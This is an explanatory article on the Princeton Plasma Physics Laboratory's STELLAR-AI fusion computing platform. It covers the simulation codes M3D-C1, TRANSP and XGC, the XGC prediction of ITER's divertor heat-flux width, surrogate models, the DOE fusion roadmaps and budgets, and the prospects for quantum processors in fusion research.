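# STELLAR-AI: the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's computing platform for fusion research

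## Fusion machines and why simulating them is slow

STELLAR-AI is a computing platform for fusion research that combines AI with supercomputing. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), which Princeton University manages for the US Department of Energy (DOE), leads the project and announced it on January 22, 2026. The name stands for Simulation, Technology, and Experiment Leveraging Learning-Accelerated Research enabled by AI (Nuclear News, *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research*, 2026). The project aims to shorten simulations that PPPL says can take months, and to connect computers directly to fusion experiments.

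### Fusion and the machines that contain it

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Most power plant designs would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in practice requires fuel hotter than a hundred million degrees. At that temperature, atoms separate into electrons and bare nuclei, forming a plasma.

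A magnetic field can hold such a plasma, which no solid wall can do. Charged particles spiral along field lines and do not easily move across them, so if the lines are bent into a ring, the particles can circulate without hitting a wall. In a simple ring, however, the field is stronger on the inner side than on the outer, which makes the particles drift off their lines and escape. Twisting the field so that each line winds around the ring like the stripe on a candy cane makes these drifts largely cancel over a full circuit.

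A tokamak, which holds its plasma in the shape of a doughnut, gets much of this twist from an electric current that runs through the plasma. External magnets supply the rest of the field. The current also heats the plasma, but it can lead to a disruption, a sudden and complete loss of confinement that could damage a reactor-sized machine.

PPPL's main experiment, the National Spherical Torus Experiment-Upgrade (NSTX-U), is a spherical tokamak, a tokamak with only a narrow hole through the middle of the doughnut. Its plasma is shaped like a cored apple. This shape has a low aspect ratio, which is the distance from the centre of the machine to the middle of the plasma divided by the radius of the plasma. *NSTX-U prepares to re-enter the fusion energy conversation*, from the organisation building ITER, a very large international tokamak in southern France, describes the trade-offs. The compact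 shape holds more plasma pressure for a given magnetic field and may suppress some turbulence. But it also exposes the surrounding materials to more neutrons and leaves little room in the centre to shield a superconducting magnet.

A stellarator twists the field with external magnets alone, which therefore need intricate shapes or arrangements. It needs no driven current, so it avoids the disruptions that such a current can cause. However, it is harder to simulate because it lacks the symmetry of a tokamak, which looks the same from every position around the ring. That symmetry often lets programmers drop a dimension from the calculation.

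In all of these machines, heat escapes faster than the simple picture suggests because the plasma is turbulent. ITER compares the motion to water boiling in a pot, with eddies less than a centimetre wide that carry heat outwards. Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor and the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain both had net energy gain as a stated goal, but turbulence was far stronger than physicists had expected, and neither machine reached breakeven. That history is a fair reason to want trustworthy simulations before building a machine.

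### Why every code leaves something out

Fusion plasmas are slow to simulate because the processes in them range from millimetres to metres and from nanoseconds to hundreds of seconds. A simulation advances in time steps, which generally must be short enough to capture the fastest motion it includes. A code with nanosecond steps would need a hundred billion of them to cover a hundred seconds, and would have to update the whole machine at millimetre resolution at each step.

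Physicists decide which part of the plasma's behaviour they need and simplify the rest. They often simulate turbulence in a thin tube around a single magnetic field line rather than in the whole plasma. *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma* (2025) compared the two approaches for ITER, where physicists expect the tube method to work well because the machine is so large. The tube results generally stayed reasonably close to the full calculation, though they put somewhat too much of the heat flow in the electrons and too little in the ions. At one position, however, steepening the temperature and density gradients by 10% made the heat flow in the tube calculation rise above 500 megawatts without ever settling, so the comparison had to leave that case out.

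Three codes developed at PPPL show how different the choices can be.

#### M3D-C1: the plasma as a fluid

M3D-C1 treats the plasma as electrically conducting fluids of ions and electrons. It is mainly used to find out whether a plasma is stable and what happens if it is not. It addresses large-scale instabilities and disruptions, and over a dozen groups use it, according to *Fast solvers for tokamak fluid models with PETSc* (Adams, Chen and Sturdevant, 2025).

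A user gives the code a starting state: the magnetic field, the density and temperature profiles from centre to edge, and, optionally, the shape of the surrounding walls. The code then solves equations for the conservation of particles, momentum and energy, and for how the plasma, as a moving conductor, drags and distorts the magnetic field. It treats the plasma as a fluid, so it does not track how particles of different speeds behave at each point, and users often simplify further.

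*Simulations of internal kink modes and sawtooth crashes for SPARC baseline-like scenarios* (Wang, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) models SPARC, a compact tokamak designed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Wang and colleagues simulated the sawtooth crash, in which the hot centre of the plasma suddenly mixes with its cooler surroundings. They started from a plasma at about 230 million degrees and found that its core buckles into a kink. The central peak fell by 20–30% in a marginally unstable case, and the flattening reached 40–50% of the original central pressure when both the current and the pressure drove the instability. The model left out external heating, fast helium nuclei from fusion reactions, and the effects of ions and electrons moving separately. Wang and colleagues therefore offer the result as a qualitative account of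 the mechanism, not a prediction of the size or timing of a real crash.

Even this reduced physics takes a lot of computing. *Nonlinear magnetohydrodynamic modeling of ideal ballooning modes in high-$\beta$ Wendelstein 7-X plasmas* (2026) applies M3D-C1 to a German stellarator in time steps of 0.573 microseconds, so one second of plasma would take about 1.7 million steps. At every step the code solves around ten large systems of equations. In a SPARC test by Adams and colleagues, the hardest of these systems had about half a million equations on each of up to 64 slices around the ring, or some 33 million in all. Going from 4 slices to 64 raised the total time for that part of the work from 181 seconds to 1,704 with the standard method, even though they added processors in proportion. A better algorithm cut the 1,704 seconds to 825. The new algorithm also worked on a stellarator test where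 the standard method failed to reach a solution, a failure that faster hardware would not have fixed.

#### TRANSP: the slow evolution of heat and particles

TRANSP covers the other end of the time range, following how density, temperature and rotation change over a whole discharge (one pulse of plasma). Its developers have worked on it since the late 1970s. *TRANSP integrated modeling code for interpretive and predictive analysis of tokamak plasmas* (Pankin, Breslau and colleagues, 2024) reports around 10,000 runs a year.

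This is possible because TRANSP treats the plasma as a set of nested magnetic surfaces, like the layers of an onion, each the same all the way around the ring. Temperature and density are constant on each surface, so the code only needs to track how they change from the centre outwards. By default, a time step in this part of the calculation can last up to two milliseconds, about 3,500 times as long as the step in the stellarator study above.

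Most users run TRANSP to interpret past experiments. They supply the measured profiles and the heating, and the code calculates how fast particles, energy and momentum leak from the plasma by comparing what goes in with what remains. TRANSP can also predict the profiles from a theoretical model of the leakage that the user supplies.

The onion picture excludes places where the magnetic surfaces break up, and TRANSP also omits the divertor (the part of the machine that receives the exhaust) and the interaction between plasma and wall. TRANSP uses rules to model sudden events. According to Wang and colleagues, it can use a formula to determine when a sawtooth crash is due and then flatten the profile by a set amount, with parameters that earlier researchers tuned to two older tokamaks. M3D-C1 computes the crash itself. Neither code is better in general, because a physicist studying how a ten-second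 discharge heated up has little use for a microsecond-scale simulation of one kink.

#### XGC: particles at the edge

Treating the plasma as a fluid doesn't work for questions that depend on the speed and direction of individual particles. XGC, the X-point Gyrokinetic Code, instead represents the plasma as a very large number of sample particles. At each step, it calculates the electric field the particles produce together, then moves them in that field.

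XGC is called "gyrokinetic" after its main simplification. A charged particle circles its field line extremely fast, and the code averages over this circling and follows only the slower motion of the circle's centre. A full description needs six numbers per particle, three for position and three for velocity. The averaging removes one, so *Difference in Neoclassical Edge Flows Between Strongly Negative and Positive Triangularities* (2025) describes XGC as a five-dimensional code. XGC specialises in the tokamak's edge, where hot plasma, cold neutral gas and solid walls meet and the fluid approximation is weakest. Its inputs are the magnetic field, the wall, starting profiles and a heat source.

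### What XGC predicted for ITER

The best-known result from XGC concerns exhaust heat, which leaks from the core of a tokamak and crosses the separatrix, the last closed magnetic surface. The heat then follows the field lines into the divertor, a set of armoured plates, where it lands in a narrow strip. The narrower the strip, the more intense the heat at its centre. *Gyrokinetic Simulations for Spherical Tokamak Divertor Design* (2026) gives 10 megawatts per square metre as a typical limit. The plates melt or erode if the heat goes too far above that limit, and replacing them could take months.

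The usual way to estimate the width of the strip is a formula that Thomas Eich and colleagues fitted to measurements from existing tokamaks:

$$\lambda_q = 0.63\, B^{-1.19}\ \text{mm}$$

Here $B$ is the strength in tesla, at the plasma's outer edge, of the part of the field that runs the short way around the plasma. ITER at full current has $B = 1.21$, which gives a width of about half a millimetre. Other fits and a theoretical model by Robert Goldston give at most about one millimetre. Physicists define these widths at the outer edge of the plasma, tracing the heat back there along the field lines, so that they can compare machines with different divertors. The heated strip on the divertor plates is generally wider.

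In *Gyrokinetic projection of the divertor heat-flux width from present tokamaks to ITER*, Chang, Ku and colleagues (2017) doubted that a formula from small machines would hold in a much larger one. They ran XGC on six discharges from three American tokamaks, and each time the width it calculated was within the measurements' error band. For one discharge from MIT's Alcator C-Mod, XGC gave 1.60 millimetres, compared with a measured 1.55. They then simulated ITER at its full current of 15 million amperes, in the scenario meant to yield ten times the heating power, and got a width of 5.9 millimetres.

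This is the source of the claim that the heat will strike an area 12 times as wide as earlier estimates. The ratio depends on the estimate used for comparison. In *Constructing a new predictive scaling formula for ITER's divertor heat-load width*, Chang, Ku and colleagues (2020) put the width at about 12 times the standard formula's prediction and about six times the widest of the older predictions. Even a sixfold increase would matter a good deal, because a wider strip gives operators more room to keep the heat load within limits. According to the 2017 paper, any width below 5 millimetres puts ITER's peak heat load over its design limit unless operators radiate much of the power away before it reaches the plates. At one millimetre, they could do that only with a very dense plasma edge, uncomfortably close to the density at which confinement deteriorates.

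The computation followed 300 billion particles and used 90% of Titan, a 27-petaflop supercomputer then at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for a few days. It simulated about 0.55 milliseconds of plasma. At that rate, simulating a hundred seconds would have taken Titan a thousand years or more. The exascale machines described in the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale's New Frontier* (2023) perform at least a quintillion calculations per second, about 37 times Titan's rate. Even with perfect scaling, such a machine would need decades to simulate the same hundred seconds.

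Half a millisecond is a more reasonable length for simulating the edge than the core, because turbulence settles much faster at the edge. The starting state is a more serious concern. There is no ITER plasma to measure, so Chang and colleagues took their first profiles from a simpler code. With these profiles, XGC produced turbulence so strong that about 700 megawatts reached the outer plates, when the heating power implied a figure closer to 100. Running the simulation until it reached a balance on its own would have taken more computer time than they had, so they flattened the edge profiles by hand three times, until the power roughly balanced. The width barely changed, which is reassuring, but they still advise caution about the prediction. The model also left out fluctuations in the magnetic field and the strongly cooled exhaust that ITER will need at high power.

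In the 2020 paper, Chang and colleagues trace the difference between ITER and existing tokamaks to turbulence at the edge. In existing tokamaks, the turbulence forms isolated blobs, and the drift of the ions sets the width of the strip. In the simulation of full-current ITER, it forms long connected streamers, which carry electron heat sideways very effectively. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the simulated strip for ITER at 5 million amperes, the same machine with a weaker current, was 2.2 millimetres wide, close to the 1.7 given by the standard formula.

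They then used a machine-learning program to search for a formula that would cover old and new cases together. The simplest good candidate multiplies Eich's width by a correction:

$$\lambda_q = 0.63\, B^{-1.19}\left[1 + 1.08\times10^{-10}\left(\frac{B\,a}{\rho}\right)^4\right]\ \text{mm}$$

The search took an hour on a laptop. The new variable in the formula is $a/\rho$, the radius of the plasma divided by the radius of an ion's orbit in the same part of the field. For ITER at 5 million amperes, the quantity in the inner brackets is 87 and the correction is below 1%. At 10 million amperes, the quantity is 446 and the width grows about fivefold. A new XGC run at 10 million amperes gave a width of 2.65 millimetres, and the formula gives 2.77.

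Later work supports the direction of the result more than its size. *Broadening of the Divertor Heat Flux Profile*, by Ernst, Bortolon and colleagues, reports experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. According to the summary in *A coherent structure transport model for scrape-off layer turbulence* (2026), edge turbulence nearly doubled the width, and XGC simulations matched the measurements closely. *Role of turbulent separatrix tangle in the improvement of the integrated pedestal* reports simulations that included magnetic fluctuations, which the ITER work left out, and found that they also broaden the strip. However, a doubling is much less than a factor of 12, and the full effect depends on conditions that present machines do not easily reach, so the real test will have to wait for ITER.

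### Surrogates, twins and foundation models

The XGC run for ITER is a high-fidelity simulation, meaning that it solves detailed physics equations with few simplifications. This takes a lot of computing power, which limits how often researchers can use it. In a May 2024 PPPL release, reproduced by SciTechDaily, PPPL physicist Michael Churchill estimated that researchers had run XGC on 30 to 50 discharges, out of thousands.

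One way around this is a surrogate model, a fast approximation, usually a neural network, that researchers train to reproduce the output of a slower simulation. *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (2026) lists the simulation code, the data, the network architecture and the training as what a description of such a model must specify. The code matters because a surrogate inherits the simplifications in the simulations it is trained on, however well it fits them. The surrogate in that paper learns from GX, a code that simulates turbulence in thin tubes around field lines, and the training runs also used a simplified treatment of electrons.

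The laptop formula for ITER's exhaust is similar to a surrogate, and it shows a second hazard. The search found several other formulas that fitted the known points about as well, but their predictions for the 10-million-ampere case, which lay in a gap between those points, ranged from 0.86 to 2.30 millimetres. Only another compute-intensive XGC run could show which formula to trust. Surrogates reduce the number of high-fidelity simulations a laboratory needs, but some are still necessary, preferably where data are sparse.

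A digital twin is a computer model of one physical machine, and its operators keep it up to date with data from that machine. People often confuse it with a surrogate, which stands in for a simulation code rather than a device. A surrogate of XGC could serve any tokamak within the range of its training without needing any measurements. Operators have to update a twin of NSTX-U whenever the machine changes, for example when a magnet shifts or a sensor fails. Engineers may well build surrogates into a twin, because a simulation that takes days can't keep pace with an experiment.

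A foundation model is broader than either. Developers train a large AI model on a wide range of data and then adapt it to many tasks, as companies have done with language. In fusion, the data could include measurements from several machines and the output of several codes, whereas an ordinary surrogate learns to reproduce one code's output for one kind of problem.

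## What was announced in January 2026 and where the project came from

In its release of January 22, 2026, PPPL presented STELLAR-AI as a way to reduce the time researchers wait for simulations and AI training. PPPL said a single high-fidelity simulation can take months, as can training an AI program to design a fusion machine. The laboratory proposes to run this work on processors configured for fusion research and to connect them to experiments such as NSTX-U, so that physicists can analyse data during an experiment.

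The claim about months is believable, although the time depends on the computer as well as the physics. If XGC's ITER run occupied most of the 27-petaflop Titan for three days, it would have taken about ten weeks on a one-petaflop cluster. But the M3D-C1 tests by Adams and colleagues showed that a bigger machine does not always shorten the run in proportion.

Surrogates could save far more time. Nuclear News reported on January 28 that PPPL expects the platform to shorten both simulation and AI development "substantially", but the article gives no speed-up factor or target for any particular code. Without a target, it will be hard to tell whether the project has met its aim.

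Jonathan Menard, PPPL's deputy director for research, gave fusion's complexity as the reason for joining computing and experiments, calling it "a complex system of systems". Designers have to make a plant cheap to build and run, but a change that helps one part can hurt another. In ITER, for example, the dense plasma edge that would protect the divertor, which handles the exhaust, can worsen confinement.

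### What existed at the time

Nuclear News described the hardware in the future tense, writing that STELLAR-AI "will rely on" an integrated system of several types of processor, but it described the platform's uses mostly in the present. It wrote that the platform "connects" computers to experimental devices and that researchers were already using it to create a digital twin of NSTX-U. PPPL described the twin only as a planned use.

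PPPL's wording is safer to rely on, because NSTX-U was under repair in January and no connection could have carried live data from its plasmas. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its fusion budget request for the year starting in October 2026, still includes money to finish assembling the machine and begin experiments.

By contrast, StellFoundry, a project to design stellarators with AI, could well have been using AI in January without any new hardware. Nuclear News wrote that it "is using AI", and researchers can start such work on the computers they already have.

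### The cluster in the October 2025 roadmap

The Department of Energy wrote about STELLAR-AI three months before PPPL announced it. On October 16, 2025, the department released the first part of a national fusion plan, according to its *Energy Department Announces Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2025). The plan sets out what the government should build and study so that private companies can deliver fusion power to the grid by the mid-2030s. More than 600 scientists, engineers and industry representatives contributed.

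The Department of Energy's *Fusion Science & Technology Roadmap* describes STELLAR-AI in one short paragraph. According to the roadmap, PPPL was "leading an effort to establish" an "AI-optimized fusion-centric supercomputing cluster" with the chip designer NVIDIA and the computer company IBM. Fusion companies, universities and national laboratories would collaborate around the cluster, which would use advances in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to train foundation models.

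The project's announced scope had grown by January. In October, DOE described a cluster for training foundation models. In January, PPPL announced a platform that would also run simulations, help design machines and support experiments in real time.

The paragraph comes at the end of a section on the AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform, one of ten "key actions" in the roadmap. DOE wants this platform to link the data, simulation codes and AI models of its whole fusion programme. A researcher designing a power plant could then, for example, use measurements from one laboratory with a model from another. STELLAR-AI would supply some of the computing power.

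DOE cites existing results to support the idea. On KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, researchers used AI to predict disruptions and used automated controls to steer the plasma away from them. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, researchers built surrogates for turbulence at the plasma's edge that cut a calculation from several hours to a fraction of a millisecond, up to 100 million times faster. That speedup does not include the computing needed to run the simulations that produce the training data or to train the surrogate.

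### Five steps for AI in fusion

The roadmap also passes on five recommendations from fusion theorists, who discussed priorities at a workshop in late 2025:

1. Train more surrogates and other simplified models on data from supercomputer codes.
2. Use the American Science Cloud, a DOE project for sharing data, computing and AI models, to give fusion data common workflows and standards.
3. Explore AI as a way to speed up the numerical methods inside existing codes.
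4. Build digital twins that combine data from a machine with interchangeable simulation tools.
5. Explore AI as a way to optimise the design of facilities and experiments.

Speeding up a code from the inside carries different risks from training a surrogate. A surrogate replaces the code, whereas a code with an AI component inside it can still solve the original equations. In M3D-C1, for instance, a neural network might guess the solution to the large systems of equations at each time step, and the usual solver would then correct the guess. A poor guess would waste time but wouldn't make the final answer less accurate. The speedup is likely to be much smaller than a factor of 100 million, though, because the code still has to do most of its computation.

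The other recommendations depend on the one about data. Laboratories record similar measurements under different names, with different instruments and calibrations. To train a model on data from several machines, researchers need to know which measurements are comparable and how reliable they are. A collaboration led by General Atomics, which runs the DIII-D tokamak, has already put data from DIII-D and the British tokamak MAST on an open platform, with automated methods that account for measurement uncertainty. PPPL leads another project, which is building a database of discharges to train models that can suggest how to improve a machine's performance.

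PPPL's announced uses fit this list closely. The NSTX-U twin matches the fourth recommendation and StellFoundry matches the fifth. The shorter simulations PPPL promises could come from surrogates, faster numerical methods or just better hardware.

### What changed in the June 2026 edition

The Department of Energy released the complete roadmap on June 9, 2026, according to its *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026). It revises the October text and adds a second part with technical milestones and a map of the facilities fusion developers will need. The number of contributors rose to more than 800.

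More than four months after PPPL's announcement, the Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) still has PPPL, NVIDIA and IBM leading an effort "to establish" the cluster. That wording alone is weak evidence of how far the project had got, because the sentence is almost identical to the one from October and DOE may simply have carried it over. The map of facilities is more informative, since DOE added it in June. It gives each item a status and a period in which DOE expects to have it:

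| Item | Status in June 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| PPPL's clusters Stellar and Traverse | Existing or under construction | 2–3 years |
| "Stellar-AI Upgrade" | Planned | 2–3 years |
| Links between DOE's fusion facilities and supercomputers | Planned | 2–3 years |
| AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform | Planned | 3–5 years |
| Complete set of foundation models and digital twins | Needed | 3–5 years |
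| Digital twin of a whole facility | Needed | 5–10 years |

DOE describes the upgrade as a major addition of GPUs to Stellar, a cluster that PPPL already uses for plasma simulations. This suggests that PPPL named the project after the cluster and then chose words to fit the acronym. Building on a working computer also makes the plan less risky than starting from nothing.

The label "planned" is harder to reconcile with the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, where DOE lists the cluster among the fusion programme's accomplishments and writes that teams at PPPL "are constructing" it. The map had a category for projects under construction, but DOE did not use it for the upgrade. Perhaps PPPL had begun preparatory work but had not yet made the main purchase of GPUs. DOE does not explain the difference. Elsewhere in the June roadmap, DOE writes in the present tense that the cluster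 "brings a new model of scientific computing infrastructure", though in a passage about priorities for the next two to three years. If that period starts in June 2026, PPPL could complete the upgrade as late as mid-2029 and still be on schedule.

The map also shows how much other work is needed before anyone can use AI across a whole fusion plant. In the next two to three years, DOE wants to train models on the properties of materials, build digital twins of facilities that test components under intense heat, and track tritium as it moves through test equipment. Much of this has little to do with simulating plasma. STELLAR-AI's computers could help with some of it, but the work also requires measurements from test facilities that have not yet been built.

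### The Genesis Mission

Nuclear News reported that PPPL developed STELLAR-AI as part of the Genesis Mission, the government programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. DOE had first published its description of the cluster a month earlier, so STELLAR-AI cannot have begun as a response to the order. It seems more likely that the project was already under way and became part of the mission later.

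The order calls for a single AI platform that draws on the federal government's scientific data. DOE is to use these data to train foundation models for science and to create AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of tasks on their own) to test hypotheses and automate research. The platform would also connect supercomputers and experimental facilities. Shantenu Jha, who heads PPPL's Computational Sciences Department, publicly described it as a way to bring together DOE's separate assets, including "importantly, the AI models".

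The American Science Cloud is also older than the order, as it appears in the October roadmap. DOE then expected the cloud programme itself to deliver new AI models through shared data and computing. In the June edition, DOE gives that job to the convergence platform, which is to work through the cloud and the Genesis Mission. The cloud's intended role in fusion is now mainly to get data from experiments to DOE's largest computers quickly, so that researchers can compare measurements with models sooner.

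DOE calls the convergence platform the fusion programme's central contribution to the mission. According to Nuclear News, STELLAR-AI will contribute fusion codes, data and scientific models. PPPL's XGC, M3D-C1 and TRANSP codes can all generate training data, and results from decades of experiments at Princeton can help researchers find where the codes go wrong.

In return, fusion researchers should get better access to the largest DOE machines. The June roadmap includes plans for coordinated use of Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. Given the size of these machines, dedicated access is a stronger argument than speed for another cluster at Princeton. Scientists from many fields compete for time on the shared machines, but fusion researchers would have STELLAR-AI to themselves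 and could reserve it for days when an experiment is running.

The Genesis Mission's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure that. The June roadmap's narrower requirement that projects certify a concrete "AI Advantage" in their work may prove more useful. For STELLAR-AI, a convincing test would compare the time and cost of reaching the same result with and without AI, including the cost of training.

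In February 2026, DOE identified 26 scientific and technical challenges for the mission, including "Accelerating Delivery of Fusion Energy". In July, it selected 278 projects for Genesis awards. Princeton University's *Princeton researchers awarded Genesis Mission grants from Department of Energy* (2026) lists four faculty members who lead projects: Hantao Ji, Egemen Kolemen, Josh Atkinson and Jürgen Hackl. According to DOE, the initiative will develop and demonstrate "AI-enabled scientific workflows" for energy, basic science and national security.

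One July award went to PPPL for a project in which AI would operate a plasma heating system. The task suits AI control because operators must keep adjusting the heating as the plasma changes, and a fast controller can react within a discharge. The project could also suit a cluster with a direct link to experiments, but PPPL's January announcement and the June roadmap both came before the award, so neither can show whether the project will use STELLAR-AI. A trained controller does not necessarily need a large cluster, and PPPL could train one elsewhere.

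### Who pays for it

Neither edition of the roadmap gives a price for STELLAR-AI, and both carry a disclaimer that the plan does not commit DOE to specific funding levels. Congress decides the budget each year. DOE says its ability to meet the milestones also depends on future partnerships with private companies.

The fusion budget request for 2027 has no line for STELLAR-AI either. The request totals $755.3 million, $50.4 million less than Congress provided for 2026. The closest category is Theory and Simulation, which would rise from $65.8 million to $72.5 million. That category supports the convergence platform as well as basic theory, large simulations and several research partnerships, and DOE does not say how much of the money is for the platform.

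The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists AI spending across the department in a separate table. The fusion programme's share rose from $24.0 million in 2025 to $39.8 million in 2026. DOE requested $39.5 million for 2027, which would hold spending roughly level, even though DOE promises in its fusion budget document to give more support to teams working on AI. These sums overlap with the theory budget, so they are not extra money for the cluster.

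DOE has also set up an Office of Fusion to coordinate the roadmap. DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $10 million for the office, all of it for "program direction", which would pay for the federal staff who run the office, not for computers.

In its fusion budget request, DOE lists only one major item of equipment with an estimated cost above $10 million, a machine at Oak Ridge for testing materials in plasma. Another $24.2 million would go to equipment that DOE does not itemise. That sum could cover a modest GPU upgrade, but PPPL might also pay for the cluster from its operating budget or with help from its partners. In the June roadmap, DOE refers to "buy-in from the technology industry" but does not specify whether companies will contribute money, hardware or staff time.

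## The computing hardware and the partners

PPPL plans to combine central processing units (CPUs), GPUs and quantum processing units (QPUs) in STELLAR-AI, according to Nuclear News. Fusion scientists already do almost all their computing on CPUs and GPUs. They have tried QPUs only on very small problems, so the quantum part of the plan is much more speculative.

### CPUs and GPUs

A CPU is the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. It has a modest number of fast cores, each of which can run a long series of different instructions and choose the next ones based on earlier results. This suits a program like TRANSP, which links many separate physics calculations but updates relatively little data at each step. CPUs also read input files, start jobs and coordinate the GPUs.

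A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split among these units. Part of a particle simulation such as XGC also suits a GPU, because once the code has calculated the electric field, it can move each particle without waiting for the others.

The next step, updating the field, is more awkward because the code has to add up the charge of all the particles near each grid point, and many arithmetic units may try to change the same total simultaneously. Pennati, Åsgrim and colleagues (2026) compared the hardware demands of different plasma codes in *Post-Moore Technologies for Plasma Simulation* and found that this kind of coordination, along with irregular memory access, typically limits particle codes. Fluid codes depend more on solving large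 systems of equations, as M3D-C1 does at every time step. In all of these codes, the processors have to exchange a lot of data, so adding more processors eventually brings little benefit.

Tuning the codes may therefore matter as much as buying GPUs. Programmers can, for example, sort the particles by position so that each group of arithmetic units works on its own patch of the grid. The benefit depends on how much of the code they can speed up. Suppose a code spends 80% of its time on work that a GPU can do ten times faster. The speed-up for the whole code is then

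$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

The other 20% of the work still runs at its old speed and now takes up most of the time.

General Atomics and NVIDIA have already used GPUs for the kind of AI training that PPPL has in mind. According to NVIDIA, they trained three surrogate models for a digital twin of a fusion reactor, using experimental measurements and simulated data. They used two shared machines, Polaris at Argonne and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, so fusion researchers can evidently do this work without their own cluster.

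In a real-time experiment, a late answer may be useless. Pennati and colleagues consider field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task) highly ready for plasma measurement and control because they respond within a predictable time. STELLAR-AI's three processor types do not include them, but this is not necessarily a gap, since an experiment can have its own control hardware and send the slower analysis to a cluster.

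### What quantum processors have done so far

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. To describe $n$ qubits together, physicists need $2^n$ numbers, called amplitudes:

$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_{j=0}^{2^n-1} \alpha_j |j\rangle$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the amplitude of outcome $j$. The rapid growth of $2^n$ attracts plasma physicists. A simulation with 128 grid points in each of XGC's five dimensions would have $2^{35}$ points, or about 34 billion. In principle, 35 qubits could hold a value for each point.

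The values are difficult to read out because a measurement gives a single outcome $j$, with probability $|\alpha_j|^2$, and destroys the combination. Researchers have to repeat the calculation many times to estimate even one average, and reading out the state of the whole plasma could cancel any gain in speed. Loading the starting state can also take a lot of computation.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Quantum computing for plasma physics in magnetic-confinement fusion* and concluded that nobody has yet shown a practical advantage from quantum computing for fusion. Some theorists have derived speed-ups for simplified plasma models, but only under certain conditions.

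#### The problem of turbulence

The mathematics of quantum processors is linear, meaning that the effect of two inputs together is just the sum of their separate effects. Plasma turbulence does not work like this, because the particles create electric fields that in turn move the particles. One workaround, Carleman linearisation, treats each power of a quantity as a new variable. Take the simple nonlinear equation

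$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax + bx^2$$

If $y_1 = x$, $y_2 = x^2$ and $y_3 = x^3$, this becomes

$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = -ay_1 + by_2, \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = -2ay_2 + 2by_3$$

and so on. Each equation is now linear, but the chain never ends, so the programmer has to cut it off somewhere. That is safe only if the higher powers stay small, which generally requires strong damping, represented here by $a$.

Collisions between particles damp a plasma, but they are infrequent in the hot plasma of a fusion machine, so the method works worst in the conditions that matter most for fusion. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2026 improvement that extends it towards more realistic collision rates, but such methods still apply mainly to weakly nonlinear plasmas with enough damping. No method in the review can simultaneously handle everything a realistic turbulence simulation needs: five dimensions, several kinds of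 particle, changing electric and magnetic fields, and collisions.

#### Nine qubits and a plasma wave

Zhu and colleagues list 34 works on quantum computing for plasmas, of which only four used physical quantum hardware. Two dealt with waves that exchange energy with one another, one dealt with the chaotic motion of particles, and the fourth simulated a wave travelling through a plasma. None simulated turbulence or tested the stability of a whole plasma.

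The travelling wave is a useful example because operators heat fusion plasmas with electromagnetic waves, which have to get through the plasma to where they are needed. In a plasma without a magnetic field, a wave's frequency $\omega$ is

$$\omega = \sqrt{\omega_p^2 + c^2k^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $k$ is larger for shorter wavelengths. The plasma frequency, $\omega_p$, rises with density. A wave with a frequency below $\omega_p$ cannot travel through the plasma, so a dense enough plasma reflects it.

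In *Simulating plasma wave propagation on a superconducting quantum chip*, Sundar, Evert and colleagues (2025) reproduced this effect on nine qubits of a Rigetti Computing chip. They arranged the qubits' interactions so that a disturbance moved along the row of qubits in nearly the same way as a wave in a plasma. When they sent a short pulse towards a dense region, most of it bounced back, as theory predicts. The wave frequencies they measured also agreed very well with the exact values after they corrected for noise. In a test without plasma, the pulse followed its expected path closely for at least half of the row and less closely after that.

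Sundar and colleagues call this the first qualitatively accurate simulation of plasma waves on quantum hardware. It is an achievement for the hardware, but a conventional program could do the same calculation with nine complex numbers, one for each position in the row. The researchers chose a problem with a known answer so they could check the result. They suggest adding interactions that would make the problem hard for conventional computers, which would better test whether the approach is useful.

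Errors limit how long such calculations can be. In this experiment, operations on pairs of qubits had an average error of 0.6%. If the errors are independent, a series of 100 operations has roughly a 55% chance of finishing without an error, and a series of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance. Sundar and colleagues used statistical corrections to recover a good answer from noisy results, but much longer calculations will need error correction, which spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones.

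Error correction has progressed considerably. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment that used 101 physical qubits to make one logical qubit in a superconducting chip, and another that ran up to 48 logical qubits made from individually trapped atoms. Forty-eight is more than the 35 needed to hold the grid above, but the processor also has to carry out a very long series of operations on the qubits with few errors.

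#### What PPPL could use them for

For QPUs, Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for problems with a vast number of possible states, nearly linear equations and an answer of only a few numbers. Nuclear News described QPUs as suited to "extremely complex calculations", which is too broad.

One candidate for quantum computing is simulating the movement of neutral atoms at the edge of a tokamak. Physicists often simulate many random paths to estimate, for example, the fraction of atoms that reach the wall. On a conventional computer, making the estimate ten times more precise takes about 100 times as many paths. A quantum method could in theory do it with about ten times as many steps. But each step may be much slower, and physicists would first have to find an efficient way to represent the atoms' motion in qubits.

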